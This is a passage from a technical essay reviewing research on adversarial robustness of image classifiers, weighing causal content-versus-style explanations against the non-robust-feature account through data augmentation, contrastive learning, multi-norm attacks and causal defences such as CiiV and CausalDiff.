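The result for coloured digits is close to the best possible, since the dataset's designers gave 25% of the digits a wrong label. For PACS, the method chose changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Random rotations seriously hurt performance there, although they don't change the correct label. Ilse and colleagues suggest that networks use the fact that animals and people are usually upright, so rotating an image removes evidence for its label.

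The method would select an augmentation that turned every image solid grey, because that would hide the domain perfectly, so someone still has to draw up a sensible list of candidates. But the method makes its choice before the test, using only the training domains, so the choice is a prediction about which augmentations will help when the setting changes. Ilse and colleagues didn't test the method on adversarial attacks.

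### What contrastive learning recovers

Contrastive learning uses augmentation more directly, because it trains an encoder to give two altered copies of an image similar outputs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that this can separate content from style. In their model, content and style together produce the image, and augmentation is a soft intervention on style. The proof relies on these assumptions:

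- The alterations never change the content.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing.
- The image is a smooth function of content and style, and both can be worked out from it exactly.
- Content and style vary continuously, and every combination of them can occur.

The encoder g has as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|_2^2-H\big(g(x)\big)$$

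The first term brings the outputs for an image x and its altered copy x̃ together. The entropy term, H, is highest when the outputs spread evenly over their range, so it stops the encoder from giving every image the same output. Contrastive learning approximates this objective when it compares each image with many others. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the encoder's output contains all the information about content and none about style, except where content reveals the style.

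Von Kügelgen and colleagues then trained encoders on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object. When they changed the style factors directly and rendered new pictures, a linear classifier could always identify the object's class from the encoder's output. Ordinary augmentations were less reliable. Accuracy was 14% with small crops alone, no better than guessing, and the encoder's output captured the background's hue instead. Accuracy was 42% with colour changes alone. Combining the two raised it to 100%, but the output still revealed most of the variation in the spotlight's position, which most causal accounts would call style.

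### A perfect intervention that leaves the weakness in place

Isolating content doesn't necessarily protect a classifier. In the earlier lighting example, the two measurements were X₁ = Y + S and X₂ = 0.01·S, where Y was the content and S the lighting. If the content varies continuously, the theorem applies, and the encoder's output must depend on X₁ − 100·X₂ alone, because only this combination equals the content in every light. The theorem therefore leads to the fragile rule, under which a shift of 0.02 in X₂ changes the recovered content by 2.

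The attack succeeds because it changes only X₂, whereas a real change of style, here lighting, would change both measurements. The altered pair matches different content seen in different light.

With the original two-valued label, one can compare two kinds of augmentation. The first redraws the lighting of every training example and recalculates both measurements, which is a perfect intervention on style. The second adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to X₂ and leaves X₁ alone, which no change in lighting could do. Linear discriminants trained on each version have these accuracies:

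| Training data | No attack | X₂ shifted by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% |
| Lighting redrawn | 100% | 0% |
| Noise added to X₂ alone | 84% | 50% |

Redrawing the lighting has no effect, because lighting and label were already independent. The noise helps because it makes X₂ less informative about the lighting, so the classifier gives X₂ half as much weight. If a confounder linked style to the label, redrawing the style or balancing the data would remove the vulnerability. The prediction that varying style reduces vulnerability therefore depends on the graph, and it fails for the collider graph that Zhang and colleagues use to explain adversarial examples.

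The theorem covers only images that some combination of content and style could produce, which probably excludes photographs with an attacker's perturbation. Suppose a third measurement is zero in every real or augmented image. An encoder can give it any weight without affecting its training loss, and an attacker can then exploit that weight by changing the measurement.

### Contrastive encoders under attack

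Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, compared contrastive encoders with supervised networks. None of them had seen adversarial images in training. All used the ResNet-50 architecture and trained for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same augmentations. A third group used a contrastive loss with labels, which draws together all images of a class. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-10 over five training runs:

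| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ limit 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary loss | 95.4% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| Supervised, contrastive loss | 95.5% | 18.4% | 24.3% |
| Self-supervised, contrastive loss | 92.7% | 8.3% | 13.7% |

The experiment shows that training an encoder to ignore the alterations, without using labels, gave no extra protection. It doesn't measure what augmentation does by itself, because the augmentations were so similar. The result counts against the claim that a network is hard to attack once it has learned to ignore style. It doesn't contradict the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which isn't about small perturbations.

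Gupta and colleagues trace the weakness to contrastive learning without labels, which pushes a picture of a cat away from every other picture, including those of other cats. As a result, the classes spread out and lie close together. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between classes was 1.19 times the average distance within them for the network trained without labels, compared with 1.98 times for the contrastive network trained with them. Training that avoided pushing apart images likely to share a class closed up to 68% of the gap in robustness.

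Their ImageNet results support this explanation. Like SimCLR, a contrastive method, BYOL trains a network to match altered copies of an image, but it doesn't push other images away. Under a very weak ℓ∞ attack of 0.25/255, a BYOL network kept 32.6% accuracy, compared with 28.2% for a supervised network and 10.9% for SimCLR. These were ready-made networks, so their training differed in other ways too. Still, the arrangement of classes seems to matter more than whether a network has learned to ignore changes in crop and colour.

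### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, changed style much more drastically. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaced the local texture but mostly kept the shapes. To find out whether networks rely more on shape or texture, they tested them on pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, an ordinary ResNet-50's matched the shape 22% of the time, compared with 81% for one trained on repainted pictures and 96% for people. Training on original and repainted pictures together also reduced a standard measure of error on corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, from 76.7 to 69.3.

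Resistance to attacks improved much less. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, attacked networks trained on each set of pictures with a short version of projected gradient descent:

| Training pictures | Perturbation limit 3/32 | Perturbation limit 3/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | 34.7% |
| Repainted | 39.6% | 25.5% |
| Both | 53.9% | 38.5% |

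The network trained only on repainted pictures did worst, partly because such networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs to begin with. Geirhos and colleagues measured 60.2% accuracy for theirs, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training and 74.6% after training on both kinds of picture. If the networks of Utrera and colleagues had similar accuracies, training on repainted pictures alone gave no advantage even after accounting for the lower starting accuracy. At the larger limit, that network would have kept about 42% of its accuracy, compared with 46% for the ordinary network and 52% for the one trained on both.

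This is hard to interpret as evidence for or against the causal account, because its proponents disagree about texture. Zhang and colleagues treat texture as style, in which case repainting should have helped considerably. Ilse and colleagues hold that the label produces texture. On that view repainting destroys content, so there was less reason to expect it to help.

The non-robust-feature account can explain this more easily, because a network can recognise a shape from fine edges, which a small perturbation can alter. Geirhos and colleagues found that their network trained on repainted pictures handled only one distortion, blurring, worse than the ordinary network did. They suspect that it relied on sharp edges.

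The reverse effect, of adversarial training on shape preference, is clearer. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training reduced the networks' preference for texture by a factor of about 2.7 and made them favour shape. This is expected if fine texture is fragile and adversarial training penalises fragile features, but it doesn't imply that a preference for shape makes a network robust. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) warns against assuming that augmentations improve robustness by increasing the preference for shape. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) found that networks resisted a one-step attack better when they learned to use both shape and texture.

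### Searching for the worst style

All these augmentations vary style at random. AdvMix, which Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, proposed, looks for the style that does the most damage. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator that builds a face from a list of numbers. Some of these numbers control coarse properties such as pose, and others control fine ones, mainly the colour scheme. Gowal and colleagues treat the fine ones as style. They reconstruct a photograph with the generator, keep its coarse numbers z_c, and use gradients to look for fine numbers z_s that make the classifier fail:

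$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z_s} L\big(\theta,\,G(z_c,z_s),\,y\big)\Big]$$

G is the generator. This is adversarial training whose perturbation set contains changes in style instead of small changes to pixels.

They trained classifiers for four attributes of celebrity photographs, one of which was smiling. They then tested each classifier on ordinary test photographs and on the worst restyled versions that a search could find. Averaged over the four attributes, the accuracies were:

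| Training | Ordinary photographs | Worst style found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1% | 15.6% |
| Random style changes | 87.0% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 86.1% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 84.6% | 42.4% |
| AdvMix | 88.7% | 69.1% |

AdvMix was bound to do well in the last column, because its training used nearly the same search as the test. The result for random style changes is more informative, because those networks trained on the same style factors that the attack later used, and it hardly helped. Adversarial training on pixels, which doesn't model style at all, helped far more. This may be because small pixel changes include slight shifts in colour, which is how Gowal and colleagues explain the benefit of adversarial training in a similar test with coloured digits.

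Brighter skin and rosier cheeks, which are style factors here, also tended to make a classifier predict a smile. Gowal and colleagues suspect that this reflects flash photography, which is common on occasions when people smile. AdvMix reduced the smile classifier's errors on ordinary photographs by 21%. These results are good evidence that classifiers rely on style and that reducing this reliance can make them more accurate.

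It provides little evidence about ordinary adversarial examples, though, because Gowal and colleagues don't report how AdvMix performs against ℓ∞ attacks. That test would distinguish the two accounts well. If small perturbations exploit the same reliance on style, AdvMix should offer substantial protection against them. On the non-robust-feature account, it should protect against them only to the extent that changes in colour scheme overlap with the directions the attacker uses.

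### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Researchers also combine augmentation with adversarial training. Several groups had found that this brought no benefit beyond simple cropping, until Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, paired it with weight averaging, which uses a running average of a network's weights instead of the final ones. Their Wide ResNet-28-10 had these accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a combination of strong attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

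| Augmentation, with weight averaging | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 49.7% |
| Small random shifts | 54.4% |
| Random colour and geometric changes | 55.5% |
| The same without inverting, posterising or solarising | 56.5% |
| CutMix | 57.5% |

CutMix, the most effective single method, replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another. It can cover a dog's head with part of a lorry, so it doesn't hold content fixed. Inverting the colours leaves every shape in place and looks much more like an intervention on style, yet it gave accuracy under attack 5 to 7 percentage points lower than the median augmentation did. Changing brightness or contrast gave accuracy at most about a point above the median. The comparison used only 1,024 images, so differences that small could easily be chance.

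Rebuffi and colleagues think CutMix helps by preventing the overfitting that occurs late in adversarial training. Without this overfitting, versions of a network saved at different points in training perform equally well but make different mistakes, so averaging them helps. They also suspect that a useful augmentation must preserve fine local detail, as CutMix does within each patch.

Their results with extra data fit the overfitting explanation. When they added 500,000 images from outside CIFAR-10, CutMix reduced the same network's accuracy under attack from 63.1% to 62.1%. A much larger network, which can overfit more easily, still gained 0.7 points from CutMix. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), from the same group, reached 64.2% without outside images by adding pictures from a generative model. The 2026 work on diffusion models in adversarial training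 shows that image generators are still useful. But a generated picture only adds data unless it varies the style of an existing picture while keeping the content fixed.

Neither account predicted that CutMix would be the best of these methods. But the non-robust-feature account doesn't require that an augmentation preserve content to be helpful, and it allows the benefit to come from better adversarial training.

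### Whether the augmentations vary the wrong part of style

The causal reading has a mixed record of predicting which augmentations help. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use their theorem to justify methods that already worked, and practitioners already knew that crops and colour changes worked well together. Ilse and colleagues selected augmentations before seeing the test results, and their choices worked, but only against changes of setting. The simple prediction that varying style brings robustness to adversarial attacks has mostly failed.

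Defenders of the causal account can reply that standard augmentations vary the wrong part of style. Crops and colour changes affect large, visible properties, while attackers may exploit faint ones. Crawford and colleagues found in 2026 that most ordinary attacks survive the usual training augmentations, which is consistent with this reply. A simulation by Ilse and colleagues with five style variables is also consistent with it. Adding noise to all five made a model as accurate in a new setting as one that used no style, but adding noise to only some of them didn't.

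The reply can't explain why random style changes failed in the AdvMix experiment, where training and attack used the same factors. The causal account would have to add that a network must be trained on the worst styles, not just a variety of them. Gowal and colleagues show that this can matter when the generator producing the styles is biased. In a test with red, green and blue digits, they used a generator trained on data in which 99.9% of the digits were red. Training with random colour changes gave 53.6% accuracy on a test set with equal shares of the three colours, while training with a search for the worst colour gave 85.0%. With an unbiased generator, random changes did slightly better than the search.

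If researchers use every permitted perturbation as an augmentation, then whatever those perturbations can change is style by von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition, and the causal account's claim that attacks exploit style becomes true by definition. Searching for the worst of these augmentations and training on them is the same as adversarial training.

The reply, like the earlier suggestion about camera noise, becomes testable once its defenders name the faint style factor in advance. They might choose compression traces, on the theory that pictures of different classes come from websites with different compression settings. Researchers could use the method of Ilse and colleagues to check whether re-saving the pictures at random quality hides which website they came from. They would then train one network on the re-saved pictures and another on pictures with an equally large random disturbance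 to the object's fine texture. If attacks exploit compression traces, the first network should be clearly harder to fool than the second. On the non-robust-feature account, the benefit of each disturbance should depend on how well it covers the directions that attacks use, which researchers could measure beforehand by attacking an ordinary network.

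## Robustness to kinds of perturbation not met in training

An attacker can use perturbations that the defender never trained against. If a network has been made robust to small pixel changes, for example, the attacker might rotate the photograph, warp it or cover it in artificial snow.

The causal account predicts that a network that relies on content should resist every change of style, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The non-robust-feature account defines a feature as robust only relative to a set of perturbations, so robustness to one set need not extend to another. Some robustness may carry over where the sets overlap, as when a perturbation spread thinly over all the pixels satisfies both an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ limit.

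Adversarially trained networks could fail against new attacks without refuting the causal prediction, because they may still rely on style. Many, for example, rely on backgrounds. Defences designed to isolate content test the prediction more directly.

### From one norm to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. One measurement, x₀, equals y with a fixed probability of at least one half and −y otherwise. The other d measurements are each a faint, noisy reading of the label:

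$$x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

Suppose there are d = 10,000 faint measurements, each averaging η·y, with η = 0.02. Their sum averages 200·y with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label y 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.04 moves that average to −200·y and cuts accuracy to 2.3%, but barely changes x₀. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 can turn x₀ from 1 into −1, but changes the sum by at most 2.

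No classifier can beat guessing on average over these two attacks. After the ℓ∞ attack, an example labelled +1 keeps its x₀, but its faint measurements look like those of the opposite class. An example labelled −1 looks exactly the same after the ℓ1 attack has reversed its x₀, so a classifier that gets one of them right gets the other wrong.

This also limits the causal prediction. Suppose x₀ is the content and the faint measurements are style. A classifier that uses only x₀ still fails under the ℓ1 attack, because that attack overwrites x₀. Relying on content protects a classifier only if the attack leaves the content intact.

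Tramèr and Boneh found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They used an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, an ℓ1 limit of 2000/255, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. In the last two columns, the attacker could choose the more damaging of two attacks for each image:

| Adversarial training against | ℓ∞ only | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
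| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |

Robustness carried over fairly well from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ attacks but poorly in the other direction. Training against two kinds of attack at once raised accuracy to 61.1% against ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attacks, and to 65.7% against ℓ∞ attacks or rotation and shift. These networks fitted their training data perfectly, and Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised images because they failed to learn features robust to both attacks. An attacker who mixed a weaker rotation with weaker pixel noise reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

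Recent defences still lose a lot of accuracy when tested against attacks in several norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks in a way that depends on the image. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it classified 73.58% of unaltered images correctly, but only 39.65% were still classified correctly under every ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under all three norms was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several norms for leading CIFAR-10 models.

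### Snow, warping and wood grain

Many possible attacks don't fit a norm on pixel values at all. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built attacks that search for the most damaging fog, snow, warping, striped noise or JPEG compression. They scored each network relative to networks trained against the attack in question, which would score about 100. The last column averages the scores for these five attacks and an ℓ1 attack:

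| Training | ℓ∞ attack | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, best limit | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Much of the robustness gained in training carried over to other kinds of attack, but there were limits. As the ℓ∞ limit in training rose from 4/255 to 32/255, networks became more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and less robust to the other kinds. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together gave a score of 50.9, hardly better than ℓ2 training alone.

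Kang and colleagues also tested a network trained on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures. It scored 14.6 on average, compared with 13.2 for an ordinary network. A network trained with AugMix, which blends simple random alterations of each training image, scored 23.2. Here too, repainting helped far less than it should have if texture is the style that attacks exploit.

In an expanded 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues used eight attacks, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and a "glitch" that shifts colour channels sideways. These are accuracies on ImageNet:

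| Network | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Average of eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The averages combine very different results for individual perturbations. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 kept 23.9% accuracy against wood grain and 14.4% against the colour glitch, but only 0.7% against the polygons.

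ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and much larger network than the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, had no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks but withstood the unfamiliar attacks about twice as well. This is awkward for the causal account, because greater reliance on content could explain the robustness to unfamiliar attacks but not the complete failure under ℓ∞ attacks. The non-robust-feature account is compatible with both results, since a network's features can be robust to one perturbation set and fragile under another. However, it doesn't predict how much robustness will carry over, or that a larger network will do better.

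Some researchers have responded by adding more attacks to training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21, of which 17 are changes such as fog, blur or shifts in hue. This makes sense if robustness is always relative to a set of perturbations, but causal defences are supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

### Random masks as an instrumental variable

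Tang and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to confounders, and want a defence that works without knowing the attack. Like Hua and colleagues, they use an instrumental variable. In their method, CiiV, this variable is a random mask modelled on the retina, which keeps most pixels near a chosen point and fewer towards the edges. CiiV also randomly varies the image's exposure.

They assume that evidence from a causal feature, such as the shape of a digit, grows in proportion to the share of pixels the mask keeps, while the confounder's contribution stays constant. If mask i keeps a share αᵢ, the network's output is:

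$$Y_i=\alpha_i A+c$$

A is the causal effect of the whole image and c is the confounding effect. CiiV penalises this difference between two masks:

$$\alpha_j Y_i-\alpha_i Y_j=(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,c$$

The causal part cancels out, so the network can reduce the penalty by reducing c. But the paper also describes confounding patterns as small local details that a mask either catches or misses. If so, their contribution isn't constant, and the derivation doesn't apply to them. The penalty may still discourage such patterns, because it penalizes outputs that vary across masks, but this effect doesn't require a confounder.

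These are their results on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to images and has no causal graph:

| Method | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.42% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 83.94% | 43.18% | 55.46% |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.44% | 40.10% | 75.02% |
| CiiV | 86.89% | 43.23% | 82.48% |
| CiiV with adversarial training | 81.35% | 54.21% | 78.97% |

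CiiV matched adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks and did much better against ℓ2 attacks, without training on either kind. On mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, CiiV still did better against ℓ2 attacks (46.08% vs. 31.92%) but worse against ℓ∞ attacks (8.73% vs. 13.52%).

Most of this protection seems to come from randomness. Randomised smoothing has the same strength against ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-100, the masks alone gave 53.19% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, and adding the causal penalty raised this only to 55.40%. The penalty mattered more under ℓ∞ attacks, where it raised accuracy from 18.32% to 23.05%.

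The ℓ2 result is also surprisingly good. A ResNet-50 that Ilyas and colleagues trained against the same ℓ2 limit kept 70.9% accuracy, while CiiV kept 82.48% with a smaller network trained without attacks. Randomness can make a defence look stronger than it is, because noise may mislead an attacker who follows the gradient from one random draw. In a related case, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on MNIST against gradient-based ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. It seemed robust, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

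Tang and colleagues checked for this danger by increasing the number of attack steps, confirming that very large perturbations defeat the network, and trying four attacks that don't need exact gradients. But none of their reported attacks averages over the random masks and exposures, as an attack adapted to this defence should. In their tests, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 57.25% to 37.87% when they averaged five random exposures instead of using one. They think averaging lets more confounding patterns through. Averaging also weakens the noise, which may also have made the gradients more useful to the attacker.

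The clearest evidence for their explanation comes from artificial pictures of triangles, squares and circles, with small coloured blocks whose colour matched the shape 80% of the time. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly changed the colour of the blocks, while attacks on the CiiV network altered the shapes. But these attacks could change a pixel by half its full range, so the result concerns large colour changes more than faint patterns.

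For real photographs, Tang and colleagues limit their claim to fragile confounders. This excludes confounders such as a keyboard next to a monitor, which an attacker can't add or erase within the usual perturbation limits. Under that restriction, their confounders are useful non-robust features, so their claim of protection against unknown attacks is weaker.

### Assigning the perturbation to style

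Zhang and Chen designed CausalDiff for the same purpose. A diffusion model learns to generate images from two lists of numbers, one for content and one for style. With C for content, S for style and I for mutual information, a measure of how much two variables reveal about each other, training tries to maximise:

$$I(X;C,S)+I(Y;C)-I(C;S)-\lambda\, I(X;C,S)$$

Together, the two lists should describe the image X, content should predict the label Y, and each list should contain little information about the other. The last term keeps unimportant details out of both lists. Zhang and Chen approximate each term separately.

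To classify an image, CausalDiff first "purifies" it by making small changes that raise its probability under the diffusion model. It then searches for the content and style that best reconstruct the purified image, and predicts the label from the content alone. If this works as intended, any perturbation that survives the first step ends up in the style.

These are the accuracies Zhang and Chen report for CIFAR-10. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values:

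| Defence | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% |
| Purification with an ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% |

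Adversarial training against either norm gave almost no protection from the spatial attack, as expected if robustness is specific to the kinds of perturbation used in training. CausalDiff withstood all three attacks without training on any of them. This matches a prediction its designers derived from the causal account. The non-robust-feature account is consistent with the result but gives no particular reason to expect it.

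However, the Robust Diffusion Classifier also withstood all three attacks. It purifies the image too, then picks the label that makes the image most probable, but it doesn't separate content from style. Protection against unfamiliar attacks therefore doesn't require that separation. The separation isn't enough either, because Deep CAMA, which also divides the causes of an image, kept only 3.38% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack in the same tests.

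The separation may still explain CausalDiff's lead of 7 points under that attack. Testing this would require comparing CausalDiff with a version that has a single list. Zhang and Chen made this comparison on artificial data generated from their own causal graph. Under the strongest attack they tried, the model with separate lists kept 71.8% accuracy and the one with a single list kept 61.4%. An ordinary network fell to 0% under a much weaker attack. On these data, modelling how the data arise improved robustness more than separating content from style did.

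Zhang and Chen tried attacks adapted to their defence, giving the attacker gradients through the whole process, from purification to classification. They also tried an attack that averages over 20 random draws. CausalDiff kept 88.48% accuracy under this attack and 83.01% under AutoAttack, so the averaging attack was the weaker of the two. They tested on 512 images, which leaves a margin of error of about 3 points.

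Talluri's review gives a general reason for caution about purification. In 2025 research it describes, the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapsed once attackers computed gradients correctly and used enough random draws. The review recommends at least 50. That finding isn't about CausalDiff in particular, but CausalDiff also purifies images with a diffusion model and chooses some of its steps at random. Its search for content runs through the diffusion model too, so the version without purification may be hard to attack properly for similar reasons.

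Two evaluations of CausalAdv under AutoAttack gave very different accuracies. Its designers reported more than 50% for both versions of the method. Zhang and Chen measured 8.76% for one version and 24.36% for the other, using the same norm and limit for the perturbations. Differences in training may explain part of the gap.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

A robust classifier should keep its answer under the perturbations discussed so far, but it should change its answer when a perturbation changes what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. Networks trained to ignore such changes still answer "3", although people see a 5.

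To make such pictures automatically, they found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within a set limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones.

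One of the tested networks came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, no perturbation within a set limit could change its correct answer. The guarantee was valid, but the network agreed with people on only 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the manually altered ones. More robust networks generally did worse. With a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of the digits that people had relabelled, and a network adversarially trained at that limit gave it for none.

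A constructed example shows why the definition of a robust feature misses this error. X₁ is the content, like the stroke that separates a 3 from a 5. It is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and its sign is the label. X₂ is a style factor that is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.6.

After rescaling, X₁ has a usefulness of 1, which the worst perturbation lowers to −0.2. X₂ has a usefulness of 0.9, which falls only to 0.3. By the formula of Ilyas and colleagues, the style factor is robust and the content is not, so adversarial training would favour X₂. Now suppose that someone moves X₁ by 0.6 in every example, which reverses its sign:

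| Rule | Matches the original label | Matches the label after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of X₁ | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of X₂ | 95% | 5% |

The formula compares each answer with the original label, so it counts the first rule as a failure and the second as a success. On the causal account, the label depends on the content, so changing the content changes the correct answer, and the second rule is wrong in 95% of cases.

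Shrinking the perturbation set so that the attacker can change each measurement by less than 0.5 makes X₁ a robust feature, and the first rule no longer counts as a failure. But the formula still doesn't check whether a classifier changes its answer when the content changes, because such changes now lie outside the set. Finding the right set is also difficult. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always matches people's judgements of class is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

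They describe the same error without a causal graph. They add a "labelling oracle", which gives the correct label for any altered image, and call features like X₂ "overly robust". One such feature in MNIST is the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well and remains predictive under ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. The concept of content serves the same purpose as the oracle, and both require someone to supply information that isn't in the dataset, namely how altering an image would affect its correct label.

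The causal defences make little use of this advantage. Tang and colleagues exclude perturbations that alter the meaning of an image, and CausalAdv covers only imperceptible ones. CausalDiff could be tested on the altered digits. If its content list captures what determines the label, CausalDiff should switch to the new answer more often than an adversarially trained network does. CausalDiff's purification step might interfere by restoring the original digit.

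On the causal account, data augmentation that varies style should help here. In the example, redrawing X₂ at random would reduce the second rule to 50% accuracy and leave the first rule perfect on unaltered data. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. These networks agreed with people more often about the altered digits, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than a network with no defence.
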